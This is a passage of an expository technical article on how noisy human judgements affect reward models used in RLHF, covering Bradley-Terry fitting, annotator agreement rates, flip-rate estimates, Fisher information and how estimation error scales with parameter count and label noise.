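# Noisy human feedback in high-dimensional models

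## What is fitted to human judgements, and where the noise enters

Learning from human feedback is a family of statistical methods in which people judge examples and a model learns to predict their judgements. Market researchers use these methods to find out what consumers prefer, and large online courses use them to turn students' assessments of each other's work into marks. Their best-known use today is in training language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, fit a *reward model* that gives any answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

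Fitting a reward model to human judgements is difficult for two reasons. People misread, disagree and change their minds, so their labels contain errors. The model also has at least thousands of adjustable parameters, and often billions, while human labels are expensive and may number only in the tens of thousands. The same amount of noise may do more damage in a model with many parameters than in one with few, depending on what the developers fit, what kind of noise the labels contain and how one measures the damage.

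### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 that contains people's ratings of answers by various language models. A participant asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, answered "Jacob Zuma", a former president. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

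A model can learn from this choice only if numbers, called *features*, describe each answer. Suppose there are two features. The first is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if it contains a caveat and 0 if not. A linear score multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With a weight of 4 on correctness and 0.2 on the caveat, the Ramaphosa answer scores 4.2 and the Zuma answer scores 0. The weights are the parameters, d is the number of weights (here 2), and n is the number of judgements available for estimating them.

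A judgement can take two forms. A *numerical label* is a rating of a single answer, such as the scores from 1 to 100 that PRISM participants gave, and the usual assumption is that it equals the true score plus an error with standard deviation s. A *comparison* records only which of two answers the person chose. To connect comparisons to scores, statisticians use the *random utility model*: each option has a true value r, the person perceives that value with a random disturbance, and the option with the higher perceived value wins. In the general form that Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse, this gives

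P(A preferred to B) = G( (r(A) − r(B)) / s ),

where G rises from 0 to 1 and satisfies G(−z) = 1 − G(z), so that swapping the two options swaps the probabilities. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's model of 1927. If G is the logistic function F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), it is the *Bradley-Terry model* of 1952, which most reward models use. Multiplying s and all the weights by the same number leaves every probability unchanged, so s is commonly set to 1. A score difference of 4.2 then means that 98.5 per cent of choices go to the better answer, and a difference of 0.2 means 55 per cent.

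Developers find the weights by *maximum likelihood*. For judgement i, let xᵢ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. Under weights w the observed choice had probability F(w·xᵢ). If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and the best weights are those that make it largest, or equivalently those that minimise

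−(1/n) Σ log F(w·xᵢ).

As Liu and colleagues point out, this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Differentiating it shows that judgement i moves the weights in the direction xᵢ with strength 1 − F(w·xᵢ), the probability the current weights assign to the opposite choice. At the weights above, the choice of Ramaphosa over Zuma has a strength of 0.015. If the participant had clicked the wrong button, the judgement would have moved the weights in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.985, about 67 times as much. Mistakes on easy cases therefore have the largest influence on the fit.

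The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and any property that both answers share, such as the topic of the question, cancels out.

Bradley and Terry's original model had no features, and each competitor had its own score. That works when a few competitors are compared often. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a public chatbot arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. But in reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so n comparisons involve 2n unknown scores, and an answer that nobody has compared can't be scored. Features solve both problems because all answers share the same d weights.

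### Three sources of noise

The Bradley-Terry model already includes one kind of noise, the randomness of choices between options that are close in value. According to Sun and colleagues, the model assumes that every answer has one true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the difference between the biases for two answers follows a logistic distribution, independently for every prompt, pair and annotator. Each annotator may then always give the same answer to a question, with the randomness coming from who happened to receive it. With d fixed and n growing, this noise averages out and the fitted weights approach the true ones, provided that the comparisons cover every direction in which answers differ. The noise also helps to show the size of a preference. A 55 to 45 split over the caveat is evidence that its weight is 0.2 rather than 2, whereas a unanimous vote would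 show which answer was better but not by how much.

People also flip labels by accident, when they misread the question or lose concentration. This happens with some probability h, however obvious the right choice is. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the method in which people compared short video clips, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person responds at random, because human error does not fall to zero even when one option is far better. A random response is right half the time, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5 per cent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the earlier paper gave no reason for choosing 0.1, and fits the constant to data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, also has separate settings for the randomness of choice and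 for mistakes.

If p is the probability that a person would choose an answer in the absence of flips, the probability that the label records that choice is

(1 − h)p + h(1 − p) = h + (1 − 2h)p,

the relation from which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, start. With h at 5 per cent, the 55 per cent probability for a close pair hardly changes, while the 98.5 per cent for the South African pair falls to 93.7. No pair can exceed 95 per cent.

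More data averages out the scatter, but a plain Bradley-Terry fit cannot represent the ceiling, so it shrinks the weights to account for the unexpected mistakes. For pairs that differ only in correctness, with a true weight of 4 and a flip rate h of 5 per cent, the fitted weight converges to about 2.65 as the number of labels grows. The label probabilities still preserve the order as long as h is below one half, because the better answer wins more than half the time. Including the correct h in the fit removes the shrinkage.

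The third source is systematic error that depends on the case. Xu and colleagues object to a constant flip rate because mistakes plausibly depend on what the annotator has to read. They let the flip probability vary with the length of the two answers, the gap between their scores, and how improbable the text is under the language model, which is a rough proxy for difficulty. Errors do the most damage when they lean in one direction. The Ramaphosa answer was both correct and far longer than the Zuma answer. Suppose annotators tend to favour longer answers regardless of merit, and write this tendency as extra weights b, so that they choose with probability F((w + b)·x). Maximum likelihood then converges to w + b. More labels make this estimate more precise, but they cannot separate w from b, because every way of dividing the sum implies the same choices. Separating them requires outside information,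 such as an expert check on a sample of pairs.

Evidence suggests that such influences are large, but does not settle which of them are errors. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants had said they cared about with how they rated 29,347 answers. The survey had not asked about length, formatting or refusal language, yet these were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the text measures meant to capture the surveyed qualities. Some of this is plainly taste, since participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. Whether a preference for length belongs to w or to b depends on what the developers want the score to mean. The influences also vary with the source of the labels. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures the traits that human feedback encourages, found a preference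 for polite answers in PRISM and in MultiPref, another feedback dataset, but none in general arena data.

A similar error remains even when the annotators make no mistakes but the Bradley-Terry assumption is wrong. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained small networks on artificial comparisons. When the comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry model, increasing their number from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When the researchers altered the probabilities so that no set of scores could reproduce them, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points, although the fitted scores came about as close to the best available ones in both cases.

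### Three measures of error

The theory mostly concerns *estimation error*, the distance between the fitted weights ŵ and the true ones. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, use the common form

(1/n) Σ ((ŵ − w)·xᵢ)²,

the average squared error in the score differences of the pairs that people compared. The formula gives little importance to a feature that seldom differs within a pair. *Feedback Forensics* puts the relevance of bold and italic text at 0.60 in general arena data and 0.02 in PRISM, so a badly wrong weight on bold text would probably add very little to the estimation error on PRISM and could add a good deal on the arena data.

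*Prediction error* is the error on new cases, for example the average gap between predicted and true choice probabilities. The third measure is the share of pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the true scores.

The three can disagree. Return to the true weights of 4 on correctness and 0.2 on the caveat, and suppose that half of all pairs, old and new, differ only in correctness and the other half only in the caveat. Three possible fits give these results:

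| Fitted weights (correctness, caveat) | Estimation error | Average error in predicted probability | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 and 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.020 | 100% |
| 2.0 and 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.051 | 100% |
| 4.0 and −0.2 | 0.08 | 0.050 | 50% |

The fit with the smallest estimation error, by a factor of 25, is the only one that ranks any pairs wrongly. It gives the caveat weight the wrong sign, which adds little to the squared distance but reverses half the pairs. The weights of 6.0 and 0.3 are far from the true values but predict best, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the top and score differences of 4 and 6 both give probabilities close to 1. Pukdee and colleagues state the general condition that a pair keeps its correct order whenever the error in its score difference is smaller than the true difference.

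In practice nobody knows the true order, so developers check a reward model against further human labels, which are also noisy. In the example, even the true weights would agree with only 77 per cent of new labels, so that is the highest accuracy a reward model could be expected to reach.

Which measure matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, which is true for picking the best of several finished answers. In reinforcement learning, the scale of the scores matters too. Training usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model, and multiplying every score by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 1.5. A reward model that ranks answers perfectly can therefore still move the language model too far from the original.

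### What "high-dimensional" means

A problem is high-dimensional when d is large relative to n. This ratio matters more than d alone because the estimation error of maximum likelihood grows with d/n. Chen and colleagues described each answer by twelve features. Across all participants, they had more than 2,400 ratings for each weight, which is ample. A single participant gave only 21 ratings on average, so estimating the same twelve weights for one person is a high-dimensional problem. These individual weights were estimated poorly, even though people differed stably in how much they valued length. Personal information raised the accuracy of predicted choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all participants together raised it by 1.11 points.

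For a reward model built on a language model, d depends on which parts the developers train. A language model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers before its last layer, and this list can serve as the features. If the developers use the judgements to fit only a final layer of weights and keep everything else fixed, d is the length of the list. Liu and colleagues give 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. With 10,000 comparisons and 4,096 weights, there are about 2.4 judgements per weight.

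Most of the theorems assume this arrangement. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) do so explicitly in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and note that training on the judgements could also change the features in InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers often replace the output layer with a single score and then train the entire network. If d counts every trained parameter, it is about seven billion for LLaMA 7B, or 700,000 per comparison in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. That count is a poor guide to the error, because training on the judgements may change the network along comparatively few directions. The number of directions that matter for the error, called the *effective dimension*, can be far below d. Fixing the features keeps d small and known, but if people value something that the features do not capture, the linear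 score cannot represent it. The resulting error, like a systematic bias in the labels, does not shrink as n grows.

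## How noisy human judgements are, and what a noisy one is worth

Researchers measure how often two people choose the same answer when given the same pair, because measuring the flip rate h directly would require knowing the right label for every pair. For texts written by language models, two people usually agree 60 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they chose at random.

### Measured agreement

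Some of the earliest figures come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which people chose the best of four texts. The authors agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, but they agreed with their hired labellers on only 46 per cent of summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared two summaries at a time. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of pairs, and researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent, excluding pairs on which someone had no preference. Researchers agreed on about 65 per cent of pairs when the same model had written both summaries, and on about 80 per cent when one was written by a weaker model and the other by a person. When they discussed the pairs, they agreed on about 95 per cent, either because discussion exposed oversights or because people deferred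 to one another.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for a separate group. The training labellers had passed a screening test that the separate group did not take, so screening did not bring higher agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. They had assessed the workers mainly on the quality of their conversations with the model and had not filtered them on agreement. The project's comparisons became HH-RLHF, a public dataset that researchers still use to study reward models.

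Datasets from 2025 and 2026 show a similar spread. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other on almost 80 per cent of 300 pairs. Other teams report a coefficient that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how often annotators agree, corrected for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same principle. The correction matters most when nearly all the labels are the same. During the construction of *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember their users' preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5 per cent of the time, yet kappa was zero, because two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance.

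*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers score 900 answers from AI assistants, with about five assessments per answer. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was low (alpha = 0.32), and the researchers suspected that workers lacked knowledge or time. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had a small group of PhD students compare outputs against a written criterion for each case. Their agreement was higher (alpha = 0.70), and the team discarded the 15 per cent of samples on which the annotators could not reach a consensus.

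Discarding disagreement makes these coefficients hard to interpret. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team kept the three most similar ratings out of up to five and had people review them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons with three to five annotators each. They too kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped samples on which even those three differed widely. They attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment as well as filtering, but such filtering can produce agreement from pure noise. If five people toss coins to choose between two options, at least three of them always match, and kappa among the matching three is 1. On the six-point scale that Wang and colleagues used, filtering still raises kappa, but by less.

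Two people may also disagree because their tastes differ. An experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids this problem by asking the same people twice. Ten participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions, and three days later they repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of cases. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. Switching to "about the same" did not count as a match, so a forced choice might have given a higher figure. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68 per cent is about 11 points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

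### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that two annotators each choose the wrong one with probability h, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − h)² + h² = 1 − 2h(1 − h).

Setting this equal to InstructGPT's agreement rate of 0.726 gives a flip rate h of about 0.16. The 68 per cent for repeated choices gives 0.20. Anthropic's 63 per cent is the agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. It implies a flip rate of 0.25 if both groups are equally error-prone, and of 0.37 for the crowdworkers if the researchers are always right.

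The summarisation data allow a rough test of these assumptions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time, and that replacing one label with the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If everyone had a flip rate of 0.17 on every pair, the majority would agree with researchers 78 per cent of the time. If instead half the pairs were easy, with a flip rate of 0.05, and half were hard, with a rate of 0.37, single labels would still agree 72 per cent of the time, but the majority would reach only 75 per cent. The observed 77 per cent lies between these predictions and is too close to both to decide between them.

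The conversion also treats every disagreement as a mistake, although under the Bradley-Terry model people can disagree about close pairs without making one. If two annotators each have a 55 per cent chance of preferring the same response, they will agree only 50.5 per cent of the time, even if they never flip a label by accident. So if errors are independent, the rate of accidental flips in the InstructGPT data is at most 0.16, and it is lower if many pairs were close.

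When annotators make the same errors, their agreement overstates their accuracy. If a fluent falsehood misled every annotator on 10 per cent of pairs and they erred independently on the rest, the same 72.6 per cent agreement would imply an independent flip rate of 0.19. In total, 27 per cent of labels would be wrong, compared with 16 per cent if all errors were independent. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when annotators could share a bias. Language models that *TaP* used as annotators agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time, well above the human figure, but this may reflect either greater accuracy or shared biases.

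Low agreement does not necessarily mean that the labels are inaccurate. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the unfiltered individual labels in two datasets. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers classified samples of these disagreements by hand, allowing several causes for each. Answer length played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 per cent. They concluded that most disagreement reflected individual taste or an ambiguous request. The exact shares are uncertain because the classification also relied on human judgement, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Differences in taste still act as noise for a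 reward model that gives each answer a single score, but nobody can correct this noise by finding the right label.

### The estimate that 39 per cent of HH-RLHF is noisy

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate a much higher figure for HH-RLHF, with 38.97 per cent of samples noisy (125,334 of 321,600). They used Cleanlab, a program that looks for wrong labels. It compares each label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on that label, and flags the item if the model gives a different label a high probability. The paper reports no human check of the flagged items.

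Cleanlab flags a label when it is surprising given what the model has learned. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button, but they may also have noticed a factual error that the model missed, or been in the minority on a matter of taste. Cleanlab will also miss an error that most annotators share, because the model learns it as the normal pattern.

The samples are probably single answers rather than pairs, which makes false alarms more likely. Pan and colleagues' reward model scores one answer at a time, and their count is close to the 337,700 conversations that *HelpSteer* (2023) lists for HH-RLHF, where each comparison contributes two conversations. If so, the model had to predict from one answer whether an annotator had preferred it to another answer that the model was not given. Suppose that every comparison is correct and that the answers to every prompt cover the same range of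 quality. An answer better than 60 per cent of the others will still lose 40 per cent of its comparisons. Averaged over all answers, even the best possible predictions would contradict a quarter of the labels, although every label is correct. Cleanlab ignores contradictions where the model's confidence is low, so it would flag fewer than a quarter of the labels, but every flag would be a false alarm.

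Results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 47.77 per cent of SHP, which consists of comparisons from online forums. It flagged only 3.58 per cent of HelpSteer and 1.44 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF, where each answer has its own rating. Better quality control may explain part of the gap, since people reviewed every HelpSteer label at least twice.

*RLTHF* (2025) gives a lower estimate, based on whole pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on all the HH-RLHF labels and found that it still preferred the rejected answer in 25 per cent of pairs. When they reversed those labels and trained a language model on the result, its win rate against the starting model rose from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent. The reversals therefore probably corrected more labels than they spoiled. This is evidence of substantial noise in HH-RLHF, but it does not establish that a quarter of the labels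 are wrong, let alone 39 per cent.

### The information in one flipped comparison

The cost of a given flip rate depends on how much a label still reveals about the difference between two scores. Call this difference z, so that without flips a person chooses the better answer with probability p = F(z). Statisticians measure what a label reveals by its *Fisher information*. For a binary label that favours the better answer with probability q, this is

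I = (dq/dz)² / (q(1 − q)).

The numerator measures how strongly the label responds to a change in z, and the denominator is the variance of the label. The number of labels needed to estimate z to a given precision is proportional to 1/I.

Without flips, q = p. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the information is also p(1 − p). With flips, q = h + (1 − 2h)p, and the slope falls to (1 − 2h)p(1 − p). Dividing the information with flips by the information without them gives the fraction that survives:

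(1 − 2h)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)).

When two options have nearly equal scores, p and q are both close to one half, so the fraction on the right is nearly 1 and the surviving share is about (1 − 2h)². The loss is larger for a clear-cut pair, because flips also bring q closer to one half than p, which raises the variance of the label. The table shows how many labels with flips are needed to match one label without them.

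| Flip rate h | Nearly equal options (p = 50%) | Score difference 2.2 (p = 90%) | Score difference 4.2 (p = 98.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 9 | 53 |
| 0.35 | 11 | 29 | 175 |
| 0.40 | 25 | 68 | 413 |

The last column corresponds to the two answers about the South African president, which differed in score by 4.2. When the difference is that large, we can estimate its size only from how rarely people choose the worse answer. Without flips, they choose it 1.5 per cent of the time. With a flip rate of 0.05, the worse answer gets 6.3 per cent of the labels, and nearly four in five of those are accidental. It is still easy to find out which answer is better, but the accidental labels obscure the few that help us estimate by how much.

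Agreement between annotators gives an estimate of how much information label flips remove when two responses are close in quality. If annotators err independently at the same rate h and would agree half the time by chance, kappa equals (1 − 2h)². InstructGPT's 72.6 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.45. If flips caused all of the disagreement, a nearly equal pair would need about 2.2 times (1/0.45) as many labels as it would without flips.

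These figures assume a fit that includes the correct h. A plain Bradley-Terry fit, which leaves h out, also shrinks the weights. In a model with many parameters, the error already grows with d/n, and the loss of information multiplies it.

### Noise that varies with the case

Using a single flip rate means assuming that mistakes are equally likely on every pair. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, notes that annotators often lack the knowledge or time to judge an answer. As a result, reward models trained on their labels tend to give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. The paper proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well each annotator's feedback is likely to match that person's real preferences.

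Missing knowledge can distort the weights. Suppose the true weights are 4 on correctness and 0.2 on the caveat, and half the pairs differ only in correctness and half only in the caveat. Half the annotators don't know who the president is and guess on the pairs that differ in correctness, while everyone can see a caveat. The flip rate is then 0.25 on correctness and zero on the caveat. A plain fit gives weights of 1.05 and 0.2, so correctness counts five times as much as a caveat instead of twenty times. Correcting with the average flip rate of 0.125 gives 1.53 and 0.27, which leaves the weight on correctness far too low and makes the weight on the caveat too high.

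Some annotators may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions about which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording and order of the options. Their answers have no correct label for noise to flip. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, the second of which contains ratings of harm. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of annotators would change some close majorities. But the researchers also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not average it out.

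Two answers can be hard to compare because they are close in value, or because an important difference between them is difficult to notice with limited attention (Xing, 2026, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*). In both cases the votes may split almost evenly, and a Bradley-Terry model will then score the answers as about equally good. In Xing's model, the probability of choosing the better answer is F(η + βz), where z is the difference in value, β is how much of that difference the annotator takes in, and η is a pull towards one option for other reasons, such as its position on the screen.

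If η is zero, the Fisher information in one label about z is β²q(1 − q). For nearly equal options, β therefore has the same effect as 1 − 2h, and a β of 0.5 loses as much information as a flip rate of 0.25. On the pair with a score difference of 4.2, flips at a rate of 0.25 multiply the number of labels needed by 53, whereas a β of 0.5 reduces that number by 40 per cent if β is known. The number falls because the vote becomes 89 to 11, and a less lopsided vote gives more information about the size of the difference. But β is normally unknown, and the labels depend only on η + βz, so they cannot be used to tell whether a weak preference comes from a small difference or from little attention.

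Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent, and B to C 88 per cent, because C's faults are obvious only next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but if all three pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first because B wins the most comparisons in total. If choices otherwise followed the Bradley-Terry model, a constant flip rate below one half could not cause this, since it would shrink every option's surplus of wins over losses by the same proportion.

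Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers. The votes differed from any single set of scores by more than chance would explain, but the difference was small and could also come from pooling different prompts and voters.

A controlled experiment shows more directly how much people differ. In data that Xing reanalysed, 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. How steeply their choices depended on the true difference, which corresponds to β, varied sixfold between participants. For nearly equal options, a label from the most sensitive participant therefore contained about 36 times as much information as one from the least sensitive. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds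 when the difference was largest. Response times thus contained information about the size of the difference that single choices almost entirely lacked. Comparing angles is much simpler than comparing two long answers, so these effects may be larger or smaller in reward modelling.

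## Why the error grows with both noise and parameter count

One noisy label contains little information, and a model with d weights has to estimate all d of them from n such labels. The estimation error therefore grows with both the noise and the parameter count. When there are many more labels than parameters, a short calculation shows how the two combine. The calculation is exact for numerical labels and approximate for comparisons.

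### What least squares does with noise

Suppose people rate answers and each rating is yᵢ = w·xᵢ + eᵢ, where xᵢ holds the answer's features, w holds the feature weights, and the errors eᵢ are independent with standard deviation s. *Least squares*, the standard method for numerical labels, estimates w by choosing the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between ratings and predictions.

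The n ratings are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Each choice of weights predicts n ratings, so it also corresponds to a point in that space. Because only d weights can vary, the possible predictions form a flat d-dimensional surface, like a plane in three-dimensional space. Least squares projects the actual ratings onto this surface by finding the point on it closest to them.

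The true scores lie on the surface, so the projection leaves them unchanged. The ratings are the true scores plus noise, so the fitted scores are the true scores plus the projection of the noise.

To find the size of that projection, choose n perpendicular axes, d of them within the surface. Because the errors are independent and equally large, the noise has an average square of s² along every axis, whichever way the axes point. The projection keeps the noise along the d axes within the surface and removes it along the other n − d. What remains has an expected squared length of s²d. Dividing by n gives the average squared error in the fitted scores:

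(1/n) Σ ((ŵ − w)·xᵢ)² = s²d/n, on average.

Suppose a model is fitted to 1,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 100, and the noise in the ratings has a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 weights, the average squared error is 400 × 20/1,000 = 8, so a fitted score is typically wrong by 2.8 points. With 200 weights, the average squared error is 80 and the typical error is 8.9 points. The developers would not see this increase by comparing the fitted scores with the ratings, because fitting the noise brings the scores closer to the ratings. The average squared gap between the two is s²(1 − d/n), which falls from 392 to 320 as the true squared error rises from 8 to 80.

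### From ratings to comparisons

Maximum likelihood on comparisons has no such exact formula, but with many judgements per weight it behaves almost like least squares. Near the true weights, the quantity it minimises is close to a quadratic. A comparison that the better answer wins with probability pᵢ contributes in proportion to its Fisher information, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the result is

(1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ((ŵ − w)·xᵢ)² ≈ d/n.

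If the options in each pair are nearly equal, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is about one quarter and the average squared error in the score differences is about 4d/n. Comparing two nearly equal answers is thus worth as much as measuring the difference between their scores with a standard deviation of 2. That is a lot of noise when a caveat is worth only 0.2. Accidental flips multiply the information in such a label by (1 − 2h)², which gives

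error ≈ 4d / (n(1 − 2h)²).

A flip rate of 0.1 raises the equivalent standard deviation from 2 to 2.5, and a flip rate of 0.3 raises it to 5.

Shah and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the factor d in general. They study comparisons without features, so d is the number of items. For any method, there are true scores for which the expected error is at least a constant times s²d/n. Maximum likelihood achieves the same rate with a larger constant, so d/n is the minimax rate. Numerical labels give the same rate as comparisons, with a different constant.

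The proof needs a limit on how large the scores can be relative to the noise. Without one, an item that wins all its comparisons could have any score above a certain level, and the worst-case error is infinite. The lower bound is also for the worst case over all weights within the limit, so a method can have a lower error if most of the true weights are zero.

### The cost of more noise at 20 and at 2,000 weights

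For an average squared error of 0.1, the formula gives n = 40d/(1 − 2h)² labels. At that error, a score difference is typically wrong by about 0.3, enough for the model to predict a 58 per cent chance when the true chance is 50 per cent.

| | 20 weights | 2,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed at a flip rate of 0.1 | 1,250 | 125,000 |
| Labels needed at a flip rate of 0.3 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
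| Extra labels | 3,750 | 375,000 |
| Ratio | 4 | 4 |

The higher flip rate raises the number of labels needed per weight from 62.5 to 250, regardless of how many weights the model has. Both models therefore need four times as many labels, but the large model needs a hundred times as many additional labels as the small one because it has a hundred times as many weights.

The same holds for the error when the budget is fixed. With 125,000 labels, raising the flip rate from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the error from 0.001 to 0.004 in the small model and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the large one. For an evenly matched pair, the typical error in the predicted probability rises from 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points in the small model, which hardly matters, and from 8 to 15 points in the large one. Noise raises the error by the same ratio in both models, but it does more damage in high dimensions here because the parameter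 count multiplies the harm from each additional flip.

If the fit ignores the flip rate h, it shrinks the score differences of nearly equal pairs to 1 − 2h times their true size, which adds an error of (2h)² times the average squared true difference. This added error does not depend on d or n, so for score differences of the same size, it is equal in the small model and the large one, and more labels do not reduce it.

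### Label privacy as a test of the product

Human mistakes are a poor test of the formula because nobody knows their rate, and they may depend on the content of the answers. Flips added deliberately to protect privacy are a better test. To hide annotators' individual choices, software can flip each label at random with probability h before passing it on. The developers then know the flip rate but not which labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, analyse how this affects a linear reward model.

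The strength of the protection depends on a *privacy budget*, here written k. Whatever label the developers receive, it may be at most e^k times as probable under one true choice as under the other. Random flipping satisfies this condition with h = 1/(1 + e^k), so a smaller budget means more flips. Chowdhury and colleagues construct an estimator whose squared error is at most a constant times

(d/n) × ((e^k + 1)/(e^k − 1))²,

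leaving aside two small terms. The second factor is exactly 1/(1 − 2h)². They also prove that any method that protects each label in this way must have a squared error of at least a constant times

(d/n) × (1 + 1/(e^k − 1)²).

The two multipliers of d/n never differ by more than a factor of five, although the constants also depend on the range of the scores. No better estimator or method of scrambling the labels can therefore remove the product of noise and dimension from the error. A privacy budget of 1 corresponds to a flip rate of 0.27 and requires 4.7 times as many labels as no privacy protection. A budget of 0.1 corresponds to a flip rate of 0.475 and requires about 400 times as many.

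The error also depends on where the noise enters. If annotators trust the developers with their true choices, the developers can protect the annotators' privacy by adding noise once, during the fit. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the additional error before squaring then falls in proportion to 1/n, whereas the ordinary error falls only as 1/√n. With d fixed and enough labels, this noise adds almost nothing to the total error. Flips in the individual labels still increase the error substantially at any n because they reduce the information in every label.

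### The range of scores

The formula 4d/n applies to nearly equal pairs. For pairs with a wider range of scores, the best-known result on reward models is the bound by Zhu and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

The left-hand side is a data-weighted distance between the fitted and true weights. Its square is the average squared error in the score differences of the compared pairs, plus λ times the ordinary squared distance between the weights. A positive λ makes errors count even in directions that the data do not cover, but it also introduces the term λB², where B is the maximum allowed length of the weight vector. If the comparisons cover every direction, λ can be zero. C is an unspecified constant.

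The term log(1/δ) grows as the allowed chance of failure, δ, shrinks, but it is small relative to d in a large model. Reducing δ from 5 per cent to one in a million raises d + log(1/δ) by about 47 per cent when d is 20, but by only half a per cent when d is 2,000.

The remaining quantity, γ, is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible score difference D:

γ = 1/(2 + e^D + e^(−D)).

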